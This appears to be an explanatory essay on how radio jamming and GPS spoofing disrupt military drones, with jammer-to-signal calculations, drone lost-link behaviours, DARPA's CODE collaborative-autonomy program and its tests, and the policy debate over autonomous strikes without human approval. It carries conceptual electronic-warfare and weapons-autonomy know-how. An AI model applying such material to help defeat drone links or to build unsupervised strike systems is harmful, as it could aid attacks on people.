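# Communications denial as a driver of greater weapon autonomy

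## How drones depend on radio links and how jamming breaks them

Communications denial occurs when an enemy prevents usable communication between a drone and the people or machines it works with. Most armed drones are remote-controlled aircraft. A person elsewhere watches video from the onboard camera, steers, and decides whether to strike. The video and commands usually travel by radio, which an enemy can interfere with. Some argue that drones must therefore be able to continue without the operator, perhaps as far as the strike itself. The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used this argument to justify CODE, a program on drones that work together when communications fail. Opponents reply that a drone that has lost contact with its operator should not use force. The U.S. Defense Department sets its limits in Directive 3000.09.

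Much of the practical evidence about jamming comes from the war in Ukraine. Both armies rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, mostly single-use quadcopters that an operator wearing video goggles flies into the target. Matthew Corbett, a U.S. Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that all but a few current drones need a person to control flight, navigate, operate the camera and payload, and steer onto the target at the end. When a radio connection fails, how much of this the operator can still do depends on which connection it is.

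### Three connections that can fail separately

The control link carries commands from the operator to the drone and returns video and status reports, often as two distinct signals. *Survey on Intentional Interference Techniques of GNSS Signals and Radio Links*, by Dułowicz, Skokowski and Kelner, describes small commercial drones whose command signal uses narrow slices of spectrum up to 2 megahertz wide, while the video fills a continuous band of about 9 megahertz at lower power. Jamming can therefore disrupt one signal before the other. An operator who loses the video can still send commands but can't see their effect. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, cites an experiment in which jamming the video channel left the operator unable to maneuver a drone that was out of sight. An operator who loses the command signal may still receive video but be unable to keep the target in frame.

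For large military drones, a local crew controls takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, and another crew, which may be far away, controls the rest of the flight through a satellite relay. According to *The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Components* (Haider, 2021), the drone's satellite antenna is hard to jam from the ground because it points upward, so an attacker would need a transmitter in the air or in space. But the satellite also has a receiver, and anyone inside its coverage area can transmit at it.

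Drones also send signals to each other. In relaying, a second drone hovers between the operator and the attack drone and passes the signal on. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a U.S. research group, cited a Russian blogger's report that Ukraine was widely using heavy "mothership" drones that carry smaller ones and also serve as repeaters. If the relay fails, the operator loses contact with every drone that depended on it. Drones also exchange signals for collaborative autonomy, software that lets several drones share information and divide tasks under one person's supervision. When that link fails, each drone may still fly normally and may even still be linked to its operator, but it no longer receives updates on what the others have detected or which tasks they have taken.

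The third connection is one-way. A drone receives signals from navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, and uses them to work out its position. Those signals are extremely faint by the time they arrive. Haider compares them to a 25-watt light bulb seen from 10,000 miles away. A modest transmitter on a similar frequency can therefore drown them out.

When a drone loses satellite navigation, its operator can still fly it if the video is good. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, reports that his team's drones had no GPS receiver, compass or inertial navigation. The pilot relied on his knowledge of the terrain and spoken directions from a navigator. Drones also commonly lose the operator but keep a good satellite fix, in which case they can fly themselves home.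 A drone that loses both has neither fallback. In another experiment that *SoK* cites, GPS jamming made drones drift and disabled their return-to-home function.

Drones can also estimate their position without satellite navigation. Inertial sensors do this by adding up the drone's own movements, with an error that grows over time. Terrain matching compares the view from a downward-looking camera with a stored map. Trench Art (2026), a newsletter on military affairs, reports that Ukrainian special operations forces use terrain matching on their best medium-range strike drones for when weather, hills or jamming interrupt the operator's link. Neither method restores that link, so a drone can have an accurate position and still be unable to receive a human decision.

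### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming means transmitting radio noise or signals so that a receiver cannot pick out the signal it needs. GlobalSpec's textbook page *EW 102* stresses that jamming is always aimed at a receiver, because the receiver's location determines where the jamming must be strong. Blocking an operator's commands requires strong jamming at the drone, while blocking the drone's video requires it at the ground station, which may be many kilometers behind the front. A jammer beside the drone's target is therefore better placed to block the commands than the video.

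The jammer must also hit the right frequency. A spot jammer puts all its power on one frequency, while a wideband jammer spreads its power thinly over many. A sweeping jammer moves across a band, so some data gets through while it is on other frequencies. More refined jammers exploit the structure of the signal they target. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communication security, describes one such jammer, by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec, that was effective at 2.4 and 5.7 times the distance of a sweeping jammer of the same power against two generic remote-control systems.

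Operators respond to jamming by changing frequencies. FPV drones in Ukraine worked mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023, but by 2024 and 2025 they used frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy found from interviews with Ukrainian practitioners and others that jammers along the front do not cover this whole range. Jamming also has gaps in place and time.

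Spoofing means sending false signals, such as false satellite positions, that a receiver accepts as real. Dułowicz and colleagues describe a static version, which makes a moving drone compute that it is standing still, and a dynamic version, which feeds it a false path. An attacker can first jam the true satellite signals, then stop jamming and send false ones, which the receiver is then more likely to accept.

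A drone that detects jamming can switch to a fallback, but successful spoofing goes undetected. If a spoofed drone's fallback is to fly home, it may fly to the wrong place.

### Why links fail near the target

Whether a jammer wins depends on how strong it is at the receiver compared with the signal it is fighting. Engineers call this the jammer-to-signal ratio, or J/S. In free space a transmission spreads out over an ever larger sphere, so the power that reaches an antenna falls with the square of the distance. The drone's antenna collects both transmissions, and if they share a frequency and the antenna is equally sensitive in both directions, its properties cancel out. What remains is:

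J/S = (jammer radiated power / operator radiated power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

Radiated power here means the transmitter's output multiplied by the antenna's gain, which measures how well the antenna concentrates power toward the drone. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* slides for cadets use the inverse of the jammer-to-signal ratio, signal over jammer.

Suppose the operator and the jammer transmit at equal power, with the operator 10 km from the drone and the jammer 1 km away. The distance ratio is 10, so the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10², or 100, times stronger than the operator's. That is a difference of 20 decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power ratio.

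By the same arithmetic, a jammer 1 km from the drone matches the operator's signal there with only a hundredth of the operator's radiated power. This is why a portable jammer is worth carrying on a vehicle or in a trench.

Some receivers can extract a signal from stronger noise, so a jammer can be stronger than the signal without breaking the link. In one of the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Practice Problems (KEY)*, the receiver works as long as the jammer is no more than 10 times as strong as the wanted signal (a J/S of 10). The jammer is closer to the receiver than the transmitter is (35 km versus 50 km) and radiates more power, so the J/S is about 23 and the link fails.

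If a drone carrying that receiver flies straight from its operator toward an equally powerful jammer 10 km away, the two signals are equally strong at the halfway point and the link holds. At about 2.4 km from the jammer, the jamming is 10 times stronger than the operator's signal and the link fails. The ratio rises to 81 at 1 km and nearly 10,000 at 100 meters. A receiver that tolerated ten times more jamming would keep the link until about 900 meters. Better equipment lets the drone get closer before it loses contact, but with a single distant transmitter and a jammer at the target, the link is hardest to maintain on the final approach.

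That last stretch is also when the operator would normally confirm the target and decide whether to hit it. Defenders put jammers near the valuable things they are protecting, so the control link tends to fail just as the operator has to make that decision. They can increase the effect by choosing when to jam. The U.S. Army's *FM 34-40-7*, a 1992 jamming manual, told commanders to jam at decisive moments, such as when the enemy needs to pass key information or new instructions.

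The example above assumes free space, which is a simplification. For radios close to the ground, *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses a formula in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance, because a reflection off the earth partly cancels the direct wave. If that formula applied to both signals in the example, with antennas of equal height, a tenfold distance advantage would give a power advantage of 10,000 instead of 100. A drone at altitude is closer to the free-space case, and one flying just above the fields is somewhere in between.

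If the operator is close enough to the drone, the signal "burns through" the jamming. In Warrington's example, a radio 4 km from a jammer can still receive its partner's signal from up to about 2.5 km away. With the jammer at 3 km, that limit falls to about 1.9 km. A jammer can also make up for distance with power, up to a point. In the U.S. Army manual's calculation, a jammer 17 km from a receiver needs 125 watts to overcome a 5-watt transmitter 9 km from the receiver, over moderately rough ground.

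By Jajcay's count, enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of his team's sorties. The team flew cheap drones with analog radios in one active sector in 2024 and 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of how a well-protected military link would fare. Jajcay says the share would have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying into jamming they knew about. But he also reports that FPV flying became effectively impossible when enemy jammers were on.

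Jammers were not always on, and communications denial tends to be limited to certain areas and periods. A jammer blocks its owner's drones along with the enemy's, and Jajcay's team lost about 3 percent of its sorties to Ukrainian jammers it had not been warned about. A jammer also reveals its position when it transmits, so the U.S. Army manual advises moving it often so that it isn't destroyed.

### Links that fail without a jammer

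Drones can lose their radio link even without jamming. At the frequencies they use, the two antennas generally need a clear line of sight, so a hill, a tall building or the curve of the earth can break the connection. Jajcay calls the unreliable radio link the greatest obstacle to using FPV drones, and much of that unreliability came from terrain. His operators sat up to 10 km back, and the signal faded at the end of the attack, as the drone dropped toward a target at ground level. To work around this, they flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there after they lost control. This made attacks on a doorway or a basement entrance much less precise.

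Distance weakens the signal until the receiver cannot detect it. Friendly drones can also interfere with each other, since a dozen teams might share a handful of frequencies in a busy sector. In Jajcay's count, at least 3 percent of all missions failed because of interference from another drone, friendly or enemy.

Sometimes a force cuts the link to its own drone on purpose to avoid being located. Haider warns that a ground station's persistent signals may reveal its position to enemy reconnaissance. Armies therefore restrict their own transmissions, a practice called emission control, and the U.S. Army's electromagnetic warfare manual, *ATP 3-12.3*, sorts equipment by emission control level. When a crew stops transmitting, its drone loses the link as it would under jamming, but the crew can choose the moment and plan for it.

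### What a drone does when the link fails

Every drone has some lost-link behavior, meaning what its makers or operators programmed it to do when its control link fails, even if that amounts to falling out of the sky. The main possibilities, in rising order of the authority they hand to the machine, are these:

1. Return. The drone flies back toward its launch point or to a place where contact is likely.
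2. Loiter. It holds its position or circles, and waits for the link to come back.
3. Continue to a fixed point. It flies on to coordinates that a person entered before launch.
4. Finish an attack on a target that a person chose. The operator has already marked a particular object, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way.
5. Search for new targets. The drone looks for something that fits a description and attacks an object that no person has picked out.

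The first two are also ordinary practice in civilian flying. According to the *Radio Failsafe* page of its manual, ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, lets the owner of a multicopter choose whether it returns, lands, brakes, continues a planned mission or does nothing when the control link fails. Returning requires a usable GPS position, and without one the aircraft lands where it is, so an enemy who jams both the control link and satellite navigation can force it to land on the wrong side of the front. If the control signal comes back, the drone stays in its fallback mode until the pilot flips a switch to retake control. Some cheap receivers keep repeating the last command they received, so the autopilot does not detect that the link has failed.

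Even returning home, the mildest behavior, can fail. Mark's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* reports on a U.S. Army Shadow surveillance drone that did not come home as such aircraft normally do.

The third behavior, flying on to a fixed point, is harmless or lethal depending on the payload. A camera drone only takes pictures, but a one-way attack drone hits whatever is at the coordinates when it arrives, much as a cruise missile does, and the person who chose those coordinates did so perhaps hours earlier.

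Some drones in use in Ukraine can already continue to the target after the pilot loses contact. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) describes drones that do this by analyzing their own camera footage. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* relays an account of one such flight, in which the drone loses its signal several times during the approach and guidance prompts then appear on the screen for the final run.

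A drone can search for targets without attacking them. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Corbett imagines drones that lose contact with their operators because of jamming, then visit a list of areas in order and scan each for the types of equipment their commander most wants found. When a drone finds a match, it works out the coordinates and flies back toward its operator until it can report. It could carry a weapon the whole time without using it.

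### Flying, tracking and choosing

People call all of these drones "autonomous", but they mean different things by the word. *UAV Traffic Management* uses it for a drone that continues its mission when it loses its control and video links. This kind of autonomy is limited to flying, which means staying in the air, navigating and avoiding the ground. A drone needs nothing more to return, loiter or continue to a fixed point.

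Autonomy in tracking is the ability to follow a moving object that someone has already designated. Terminal guidance, which automatically steers a drone onto its target in the last part of a flight, often depends on it. A drone can track well and be poor at everything else. For example, an FPV drone with a target lock may still need a skilled pilot for the first 9 km.

Autonomy in target selection is the ability to choose which object or specific group of objects to engage. This ability separates the fifth behavior from the fourth, and the dispute over communications denial is mainly about it. Few people object to a drone that flies itself home, but many more object when a drone decides, with nobody watching, that a particular truck is the enemy's.

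The categories overlap a little. If a tracker slips from the tank it was following to the bus beside it, the drone has in effect changed targets, though its designers gave it no authority to choose. Corbett's scouting drone picks out likely targets by itself but leaves the decision to use force to someone else. The jamming arithmetic cannot settle how far down the list a drone should go, but it shows why that choice has to be made before takeoff, since nobody can send the drone new instructions once the link has failed.

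## The case for drones that carry on without a link, and DARPA's CODE program

U.S. officials who want more autonomy in drones expect jamming in any serious future war. Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, quotes General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer, telling a conference in September 2026 that U.S. formations should expect to be "jammed across the spectrum" from now on. Caine cited Ukraine, where some FPV drones use computer vision to keep flying at a target after they lose GPS or the pilot's signal. In his view, this gives small units affordable precision.

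Caine was describing a battlefield, and he didn't lay out a full argument for autonomy. Other Pentagon officials have supplied the rest since 2014. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A capable enemy will jam the control link, and probably satellite navigation too.
2. A drone that needs constant human control will then fail in its mission, and the enemy may well destroy it.
3. Important targets move, so a plan that someone programmed before launch will soon be out of date.
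4. Drones must therefore be able to sense what is around them, decide what to do and cooperate with each other, using only the computers they carry.

### Jammed links and moving targets

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) reports that DARPA expected future conflicts to be "much less permissive" than those of the time, with targets that relocate and enemies who contest the radio spectrum. By 2026 the Pentagon was making jamming part of how it chose drones to buy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) records a March hearing with Travis Metz, who runs a $1.1 billion program to buy small attack drones. He said that in the next round of trials, in August, testers would deny the competing drones both satellite navigation and communications,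 and a counter-drone task force would try to knock all of them down. He also wanted drones that a pilot doesn't have to fly at every moment.

Metz let companies choose how to solve the problem and did not prescribe autonomy. At the first trials, at Fort Benning, Georgia, some drones used fiber-optic cable and others used automated target recognition for the last 100 meters.

Most of the United States' larger drones need a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator at all times, plus numerous analysts, all connected by data link, according to *CODE*, DARPA's web page on the program. If such a drone lost its link, it would revert to its last programmed mission (DARPA, 2019). Nobody could update that mission, so the drone would carry out a plan that may no longer suit the situation.

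How much this matters depends on whether the target can move. A bridge will still be there when the drone arrives. But if a drone flies at 500 km/h toward a missile launcher 500 km away, the trip takes an hour, and a launcher driving at 40 km/h could by then be anywhere within 40 km of its starting point, an area of about 5,000 square kilometers. The original coordinates are nearly useless, so the drone has to search. Several drones can search faster than one, which is much of the military case for making them cooperate.

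The argument so far supports a drone that searches without an operator. Justifying one that also strikes without an operator requires the further claim that waiting for a person's approval would take too long. A scouting drone like the one Corbett imagines could find the launcher, fly back into radio range and report it, but the launcher could drive off in the meantime. DARPA implies this claim in its announcements more than it argues for it. Its recurring goal for CODE was "dynamic, long-distance engagements" of highly mobile targets on land and at sea, in places where the enemy contests the spectrum.

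### What DARPA wanted CODE to fix

CODE stands for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment. DARPA invited proposals in April 2014 and planned three phases, with $14.3 million for analysis and early design, $15 million for detailed design and first flights, and $25 million for a full demonstration. The money would fund software for the military's existing aircraft.

DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), an invitation to two industry meetings, lists four problems with the existing fleet. Missiles couldn't adapt to a changing situation, and drones depended heavily on their operators. Making either harder to shoot down by traditional methods would be expensive or impossible. Aircraft near the enemy worked separately and relied on distant assets for navigation, targeting and communication. Drones also needed large crews, which were expensive and slow to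 react.

Jamming makes drones' dependence on operators and distant assets a bigger problem. But crews would be too large even with perfect radio links, and DARPA gave this problem a lot of weight. *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) sets out DARPA's aim to go from several people per drone to one person commanding six or more. Jean-Charles Ledé, the program manager, promised less reliance on high-bandwidth links, smaller crews and lower costs in the same statement.

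One person can't fly six drones by hand, so the drones would need much of the same software even if their radio links couldn't be jammed. Supervising several drones also leaves a person with less attention for each one, including at the moment of a strike. People who defend programs like CODE purely as a response to jamming therefore leave out part of the motive, which is to have fewer people operate more drones.

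DARPA also hoped to save money on aircraft. An aircraft that carries all the sensors and weapons for a mission is expensive, and losing it could wreck the mission. A team of cheaper aircraft with different equipment could do the same job and carry on after losing some of them.

The 2015 invitation counts cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft, so some of the aircraft that DARPA wanted to work without a communications link were themselves weapons.

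### How the software was meant to work

DARPA's researchers had to enable each aircraft to manage its own flight and equipment, make several aircraft work as a team, and build an interface through which one person could command them. They had to do all this in an open software architecture that other companies could add to. The agency's descriptions cover a mission from start to finish.

A commander begins by setting a task. In an example from DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), the commander circles some drones on a screen, says "This is Group 1," circles part of the map and tells Group 1 to search it. The software forms the group, divides the search among its members and reassigns their earlier tasks to the rest of the team.

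Each drone then monitors its own condition and shares data to build a common picture of the area, which lets one aircraft make up for what another lacks. A drone with a long-range sensor can locate a target and guide a less capable drone until that drone's own sensors can detect it. Two drones can view an object from different angles, or with different kinds of sensor, so the software can identify it more reliably. Drones can also relay messages, help a teammate that has lost its position, and arrive in numbers that overwhelm the defenses.

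Next, the software recommends an action to the supervisor, who in the 2015 account approves it, disapproves it or tells the team to collect more data. In the 2016 account, the interface shows the new plan and its effect on other objectives, then either executes the plan directly or waits for approval, "depending on pre-set mission rules," which made approval optional for at least some kinds of plan. If the enemy shoots down a drone or an unexpected threat appears, the team replans, and it can recruit CODE-equipped drones from friendly forces nearby.

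How much of this a person can supervise depends on how much data gets through. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, reports that CODE's technical specifications told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the commander, roughly the speed of a 1997 dial-up modem. That rules out the high-definition video that drone crews are used to. But Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, argues that it's plenty for approving targets. An untrained person can make out a military vehicle in a fuzzy snapshot of 10 to 20 kilobytes (80 to 160 kilobits), which would take about 1.6 to 3.2 seconds to send. On these numbers, a person could have kept approving CODE's targets even under fairly heavy jamming, as long as the link didn't fail completely.

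Links between the drones are easier to keep because the drones are close together. Bradford Tousley, who headed the DARPA office that ran CODE, told Scharre that it's one thing to jam a link over 1,000 miles and another to jam one between two missiles flying perhaps 300 meters apart. The formula for the jammer-to-signal ratio supports his point. With equal radiated power and a jammer 10 km away, a signal from a teammate 300 meters away arrives about 1,100 times stronger than the jamming, while a signal from a commander 100 km away arrives 100 times weaker. An enemy can thus cut a team off from its commander while the drones continue to exchange data, so the commander responsible for the fight lacks the current information that the team has.

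Tousley expected jamming to be common but not everywhere or constant, and he still wanted a low-data-rate link to keep a person involved.

### The first flights

In Phase 1, which was over by June 2016, teams showed in simulation that collaborative autonomy could be useful and picked about 20 autonomous behaviors to develop. DARPA awarded Phase 2 contracts to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which would work with six smaller companies from Phase 1. The plan was to implement some of the behaviors and fly one or two real aircraft alongside several virtual ones.

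DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) describes the flights that followed at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake in California. Both teams used RQ-23 Tigershark drones, which they had modified so that CODE could control direction, altitude, speed and sensors. The flights mainly checked the software architecture and the test setup. Ledé said they had exceeded their objectives for the infrastructure, but he was more reserved about collaborative autonomy itself, citing "promising progress." In January 2018 DARPA announced that Raytheon alone would complete the software in Phase 3.

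### The tests at Yuma

The harder tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground, a U.S. Army site in the Arizona desert. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests there, with up to six real drones and 24 virtual ones standing in for strike aircraft. A human commander gave the drones their objectives and supervised them at first, but in some scenarios they then had to operate without communications or GPS for extended periods.

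Behind a simulated air defense system, the drones navigated and searched for, located and engaged both planned targets and others that appeared during the mission. DARPA said that when communications degraded or failed, the drones kept to the intent of the mission plan and pursued its objectives "without live human direction."

The final demonstration followed in February 2019. Six Tigersharks took off one after another, and a team in a small operations center tracked them on a map alongside as many as 14 virtual aircraft. Over four runs, the team activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to test the drones. DARPA reported that the aircraft carried out their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Scott Wierzbanowski, by then the program manager, said the hardest part of the program was keeping the aircraft working together in degraded conditions.

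Neither account mentions a live weapon. The targets in the 2019 runs existed only in a simulation network that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built. When DARPA wrote in 2018 that drones could "engage" a target, it was describing surrogate aircraft in a partly simulated battle.

The tests are decent evidence for the part of the argument about flying and teamwork. Six real aircraft kept up a coordinated mission after losing contact with their commander and their satellite navigation, and they adjusted when the situation changed, which a drone that reverts to its last programmed mission can't do.

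They are much weaker evidence that a cut-off drone can choose the right target. A camera can't see a virtual missile launcher, so in 2019 the simulation presumably supplied the detections, or at least the raw material for them. Software that gets its inputs this way doesn't have to tell a real launcher from a decoy or a fuel truck. DARPA's two accounts also contain nothing about civilians or friendly troops near the targets, how many targets the drones found or missed, or whether they ever attacked the wrong thing.

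It is also unclear how hard the test conditions were, because DARPA doesn't explain how the testers denied communications. If they switched off a radio channel, every drone would lose contact completely and at a known time. Real jamming is often patchier. Some messages arrive late and some drones miss an update that others receive, so a team can end up working from two versions of the plan.

The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. The testers scaled down the simulated threats to match, which may have kept the reaction times realistic. But radio signal strength doesn't change in proportion to distance, so if the drones flew at a tenth of the usual distance from each other, their signals would be 100 times stronger.

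Before these tests, Tousley had told Scharre that evaluation was his biggest worry. He said commanders won't use an autonomous system they don't trust, and he feared that the technology was advancing faster than anyone's ability to test it. Scharre notes that testers could run millions of simulations and still struggle to cover every situation a swarm might meet. Tousley also accepted that software able to carry out a mission could carry it out against the wrong target, and he wanted every possible fail-safe against that.

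### CODE after DARPA

DARPA ended its part of the program in 2019 and handed the software to Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and supports aircraft for the U.S. Navy. The command had already built a repository of the program's algorithms. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at its aircraft division, offered the software and a secure development environment to the rest of the Defense Department. Shephard Media's *US continues effort to harden UAVs against electromagnetic attack* describes CODE as one of DARPA's leading efforts on air operations in a contested spectrum.

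CODE soon flew on a bigger aircraft. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020) reports that on October 28, 2020, the company flew an Avenger, a jet-powered drone, with CODE on board for an air-to-air targeting mission. Ball's *DARPA CODE Autonomy Engine Demonstrated on Avenger UAS* (2020) states that the software maneuvered the aircraft for over two hours without input from a human pilot. ExecutiveBiz's *General Atomics Demos Autonomy Software in Avenger UAV Flight Test* (2020) reports that the Avenger coordinated with five virtual aircraft to search for airborne targets.

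This flight partly addresses the worry about slow Tigersharks, since CODE could evidently control a jet. It is weaker evidence about jamming, because the Avenger had a networked radio for mission communications. The company's president, David Alexander, stressed staffing in The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission*, explaining that operators could give less input, which would allow better use of people in complex air battles. In 2015, DARPA had made the same argument about crews.

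CODE has since been influential mainly as a standard component that companies build on in other projects. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Flies Autonomous Collaboration Using Avenger UAS* describes a flight in which the government's CODE software worked with an infrared sensor that searches for and tracks other aircraft. An article in Seapower presents CODE as one of the government standards that could speed up work on collaborative combat aircraft, which are drones meant to fight alongside crewed jets. The rules that operators load determine whether a drone using CODE may fire without approval, and the flight reports don't cover those rules.

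### Who could authorize a strike

DARPA's description of the human role in CODE changed. In January 2015 it said the supervisor would "approve, disapprove or direct the team to collect more data." In November 2018 it said the drones pursued their objectives with no live human direction.

These statements don't contradict each other, since the 2015 account has a supervisor in contact with the drones and the 2018 report covers what happened when contact failed. But nobody can approve a recommendation that never arrives. Some other rule has to take over, and there are at least three candidates:

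- The drones search and track but hold fire until the link comes back.
- They attack only targets that the commander picked before launch.
- They also attack new targets that fit the commander's instructions.

The Yuma report appears to fit the most permissive rule, because the drones engaged pop-up targets in scenarios without communications, but it isn't conclusive. DARPA described communications as "degraded or denied," so a commander may have approved some engagements over a weak link. The test also used no live weapons, so the engineers may have wanted to show what the software could do without taking a view on what a commander should allow.

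DARPA's other descriptions don't settle whether a person must approve every strike. An October 2016 copy of its program page describes a supervisor who approves or disapproves the team's actions, and, in the same paragraph, drones that find targets and engage them "as appropriate under established rules of engagement." Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when its forces may use force and against whom, and they may or may not require a person to approve every strike.

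Scharre reviewed the public material on CODE and found what he calls a mixed picture. In a DARPA video from May 2016, an operator sends up to four drones, called Disco Group, to destroy all antiaircraft artillery inside a box on the map. When the drones find suspected targets, the operator confirms what they are, but this doesn't yet give the drones permission to fire. A few seconds later, a tone signals that a plan is ready to strike an SA-12, a surface-to-air missile system that the software has identified with 90 percent confidence. The operator looks at a photo and a diagram showing a hospital just outside the expected damage area, then clicks "Yes." The original order was about artillery and the SA-12 fires missiles, so the operator was making a real decision about a new kind of target.

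In another DARPA video, two teams set out to destroy a surface-to-air missile that a person selected before launch. When a "critical pop-up target" appears, one team diverts to attack it and the other continues to the missile. A commander supervises, but the team doesn't need further permission to attack. Scharre describes the commander as "on the loop," meaning able to step in, as opposed to "in the loop," where the attack can't go ahead without approval.

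A human on the loop needs the link as much as a human in the loop does. Without a link, a drone that needs approval can't attack, but a drone that only allows a veto can attack with nobody able to veto it. If the drones in this video lost contact just before the pop-up target appeared and kept the same permissions, they would select and attack it without human supervision.

DARPA's instructions to developers were no clearer. The agency asked for a compact set of targeting information so that the commander could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This wording comes from Directive 3000.09, which doesn't ban autonomous weapons. This approach also depends on the information reaching the commander.

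When Scharre asked him directly, Tousley said the final decision was with humans, "period," but he didn't mean that a person would have to approve each target. He called that a matter for the rules of engagement, which might be looser in a very intense war against an equal opponent. People would still direct the mission as a whole. Tousley saw DARPA's job as showing what was technically possible and letting others decide whether to use it. Scharre thought Tousley wasn't being evasive and just didn't see approval of each target as the central issue.

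Scharre doesn't think CODE aimed to build autonomous weapons, but he thinks it left room for drones to attack pop-up threats on their own if jamming cut them off. Automatic target recognition had historically been too poor to trust with such attacks. Combining views from several drones might improve it, which would make autonomous attacks more tempting. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, went further and told Scharre that projects like CODE seemed to show that the United States expected to be able to deploy such weapons one day.

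Scharre published his book in April 2018, about seven months before DARPA announced the Yuma results. He worked from videos, program documents and interviews, so his reading concerns what the design permitted. The later test reports are consistent with his reading but don't show what permissions an armed version would have.

Pentagon officials were still leaving this question open in 2026. At the March hearing, Metz assured senators that operators of the new small drones are on the loop "100 percent of the time." He didn't explain how that would work in the August trials, where testers planned to cut communications. Senator Mark Kelly brought up the LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that U.S. forces had just used in combat for the first time, against Iran. He said it had autonomous anti-jamming features and, he believed, some ability to swarm. He asked whether a person has to make the final decision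 to strike, or whether such a system can attack autonomously once activated. Major General Steven Marks, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, had already offered to discuss the LUCAS in a classified briefing. On the general question, he answered that every weapon and commander must comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly replied that he wasn't sure the law had dealt with the issue.

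## The case for withholding force when the link is lost

Senator Kelly had asked whether a person has to make the final decision to strike. Opponents of autonomous strikes say yes, so they think a drone that can't communicate with anyone should hold fire. Some would still let it finish an attack on a target its operator had already picked, but not find and attack a new one.

Some of these opponents argue as soldiers who don't want to lose control of their own weapons, and others as lawyers and humanitarians who worry about who gets killed.

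### Command and the tether

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the link to a human operator a "tether" and describes dependence on it as the critical weakness shared by all of today's drones, ground robots and crewless boats. Schwencke (2026) takes the opposite side in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, arguing that the preference for keeping a human on the loop is "more than a normative one", meaning that the case for the tether doesn't rest on ethics alone.

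The military reason for requiring a link is that commanders need it to control a weapon after launch. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* lists five things human commanders must remain able to do with an autonomous system: initiate its actions, monitor them, intervene, redirect them and terminate them. If jamming completely cuts the link after a commander launches a drone, the commander can no longer do the last four.

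Suppose a drone takes off at 11:00 with orders to destroy any rocket launcher in a certain valley, and loses its link at 11:20. At 11:30 friendly troops capture the valley, along with two launchers. Headquarters now knows the order is wrong but can't cancel it. A ceasefire at noon would create the same problem, and a strike after it could restart the war. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarizes a related warning from David Petraeus, a retired U.S. general, and his co-author. If one side's autonomous systems attack at machine speed, the other side's autonomous defenses may respond in kind within minutes. A government can't halt its own side's attacks in such an exchange if it has lost the link to its drones.

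How much command an officer loses when the link fails depends on how much the weapon can still decide, and for how long. Commanders already use weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells, and nobody thinks they have lost command of them. But a shell lands within a minute or two, roughly where someone aimed it, while a drone that searches for targets may fly for hours over a large area and choose among objects its commander has never seen. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the U.S. Air Force's Air University, proposes judging autonomous weapons on the similar grounds of time, geography and discernment. On these grounds, the command argument is strong against a cut-off drone that searches for new targets, and fairly weak against one that flies its last two kilometers to a tank its operator marked.

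In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) makes the argument from his experience of close combat. In August 2009 he led a U.S. Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in the same place, so he authorized his men to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, but that it should only inform the person deciding, because AI computes but does not judge.

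The story is better evidence for keeping the link than for relying on human judgment, since a trained officer with working radios and every available source got it wrong. Ramos remembers a panicked radio call, and no such call can reach a drone that has been cut off. He limits his claim to ground combat, and writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is less clutter to confuse them.

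### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a U.S. advocacy group that works on AI policy, asked Congress to write a minimum of human involvement into law. The group concedes that communications denial is the strongest operational case for taking humans out of the immediate decision, because a drone without autonomy may go "inert" when the enemy jams it. But it thinks the arguments for and against fully autonomous attacks are "built from the same set of facts," because autonomy is most useful when the link fails, which is also when nobody is available to catch its mistakes.

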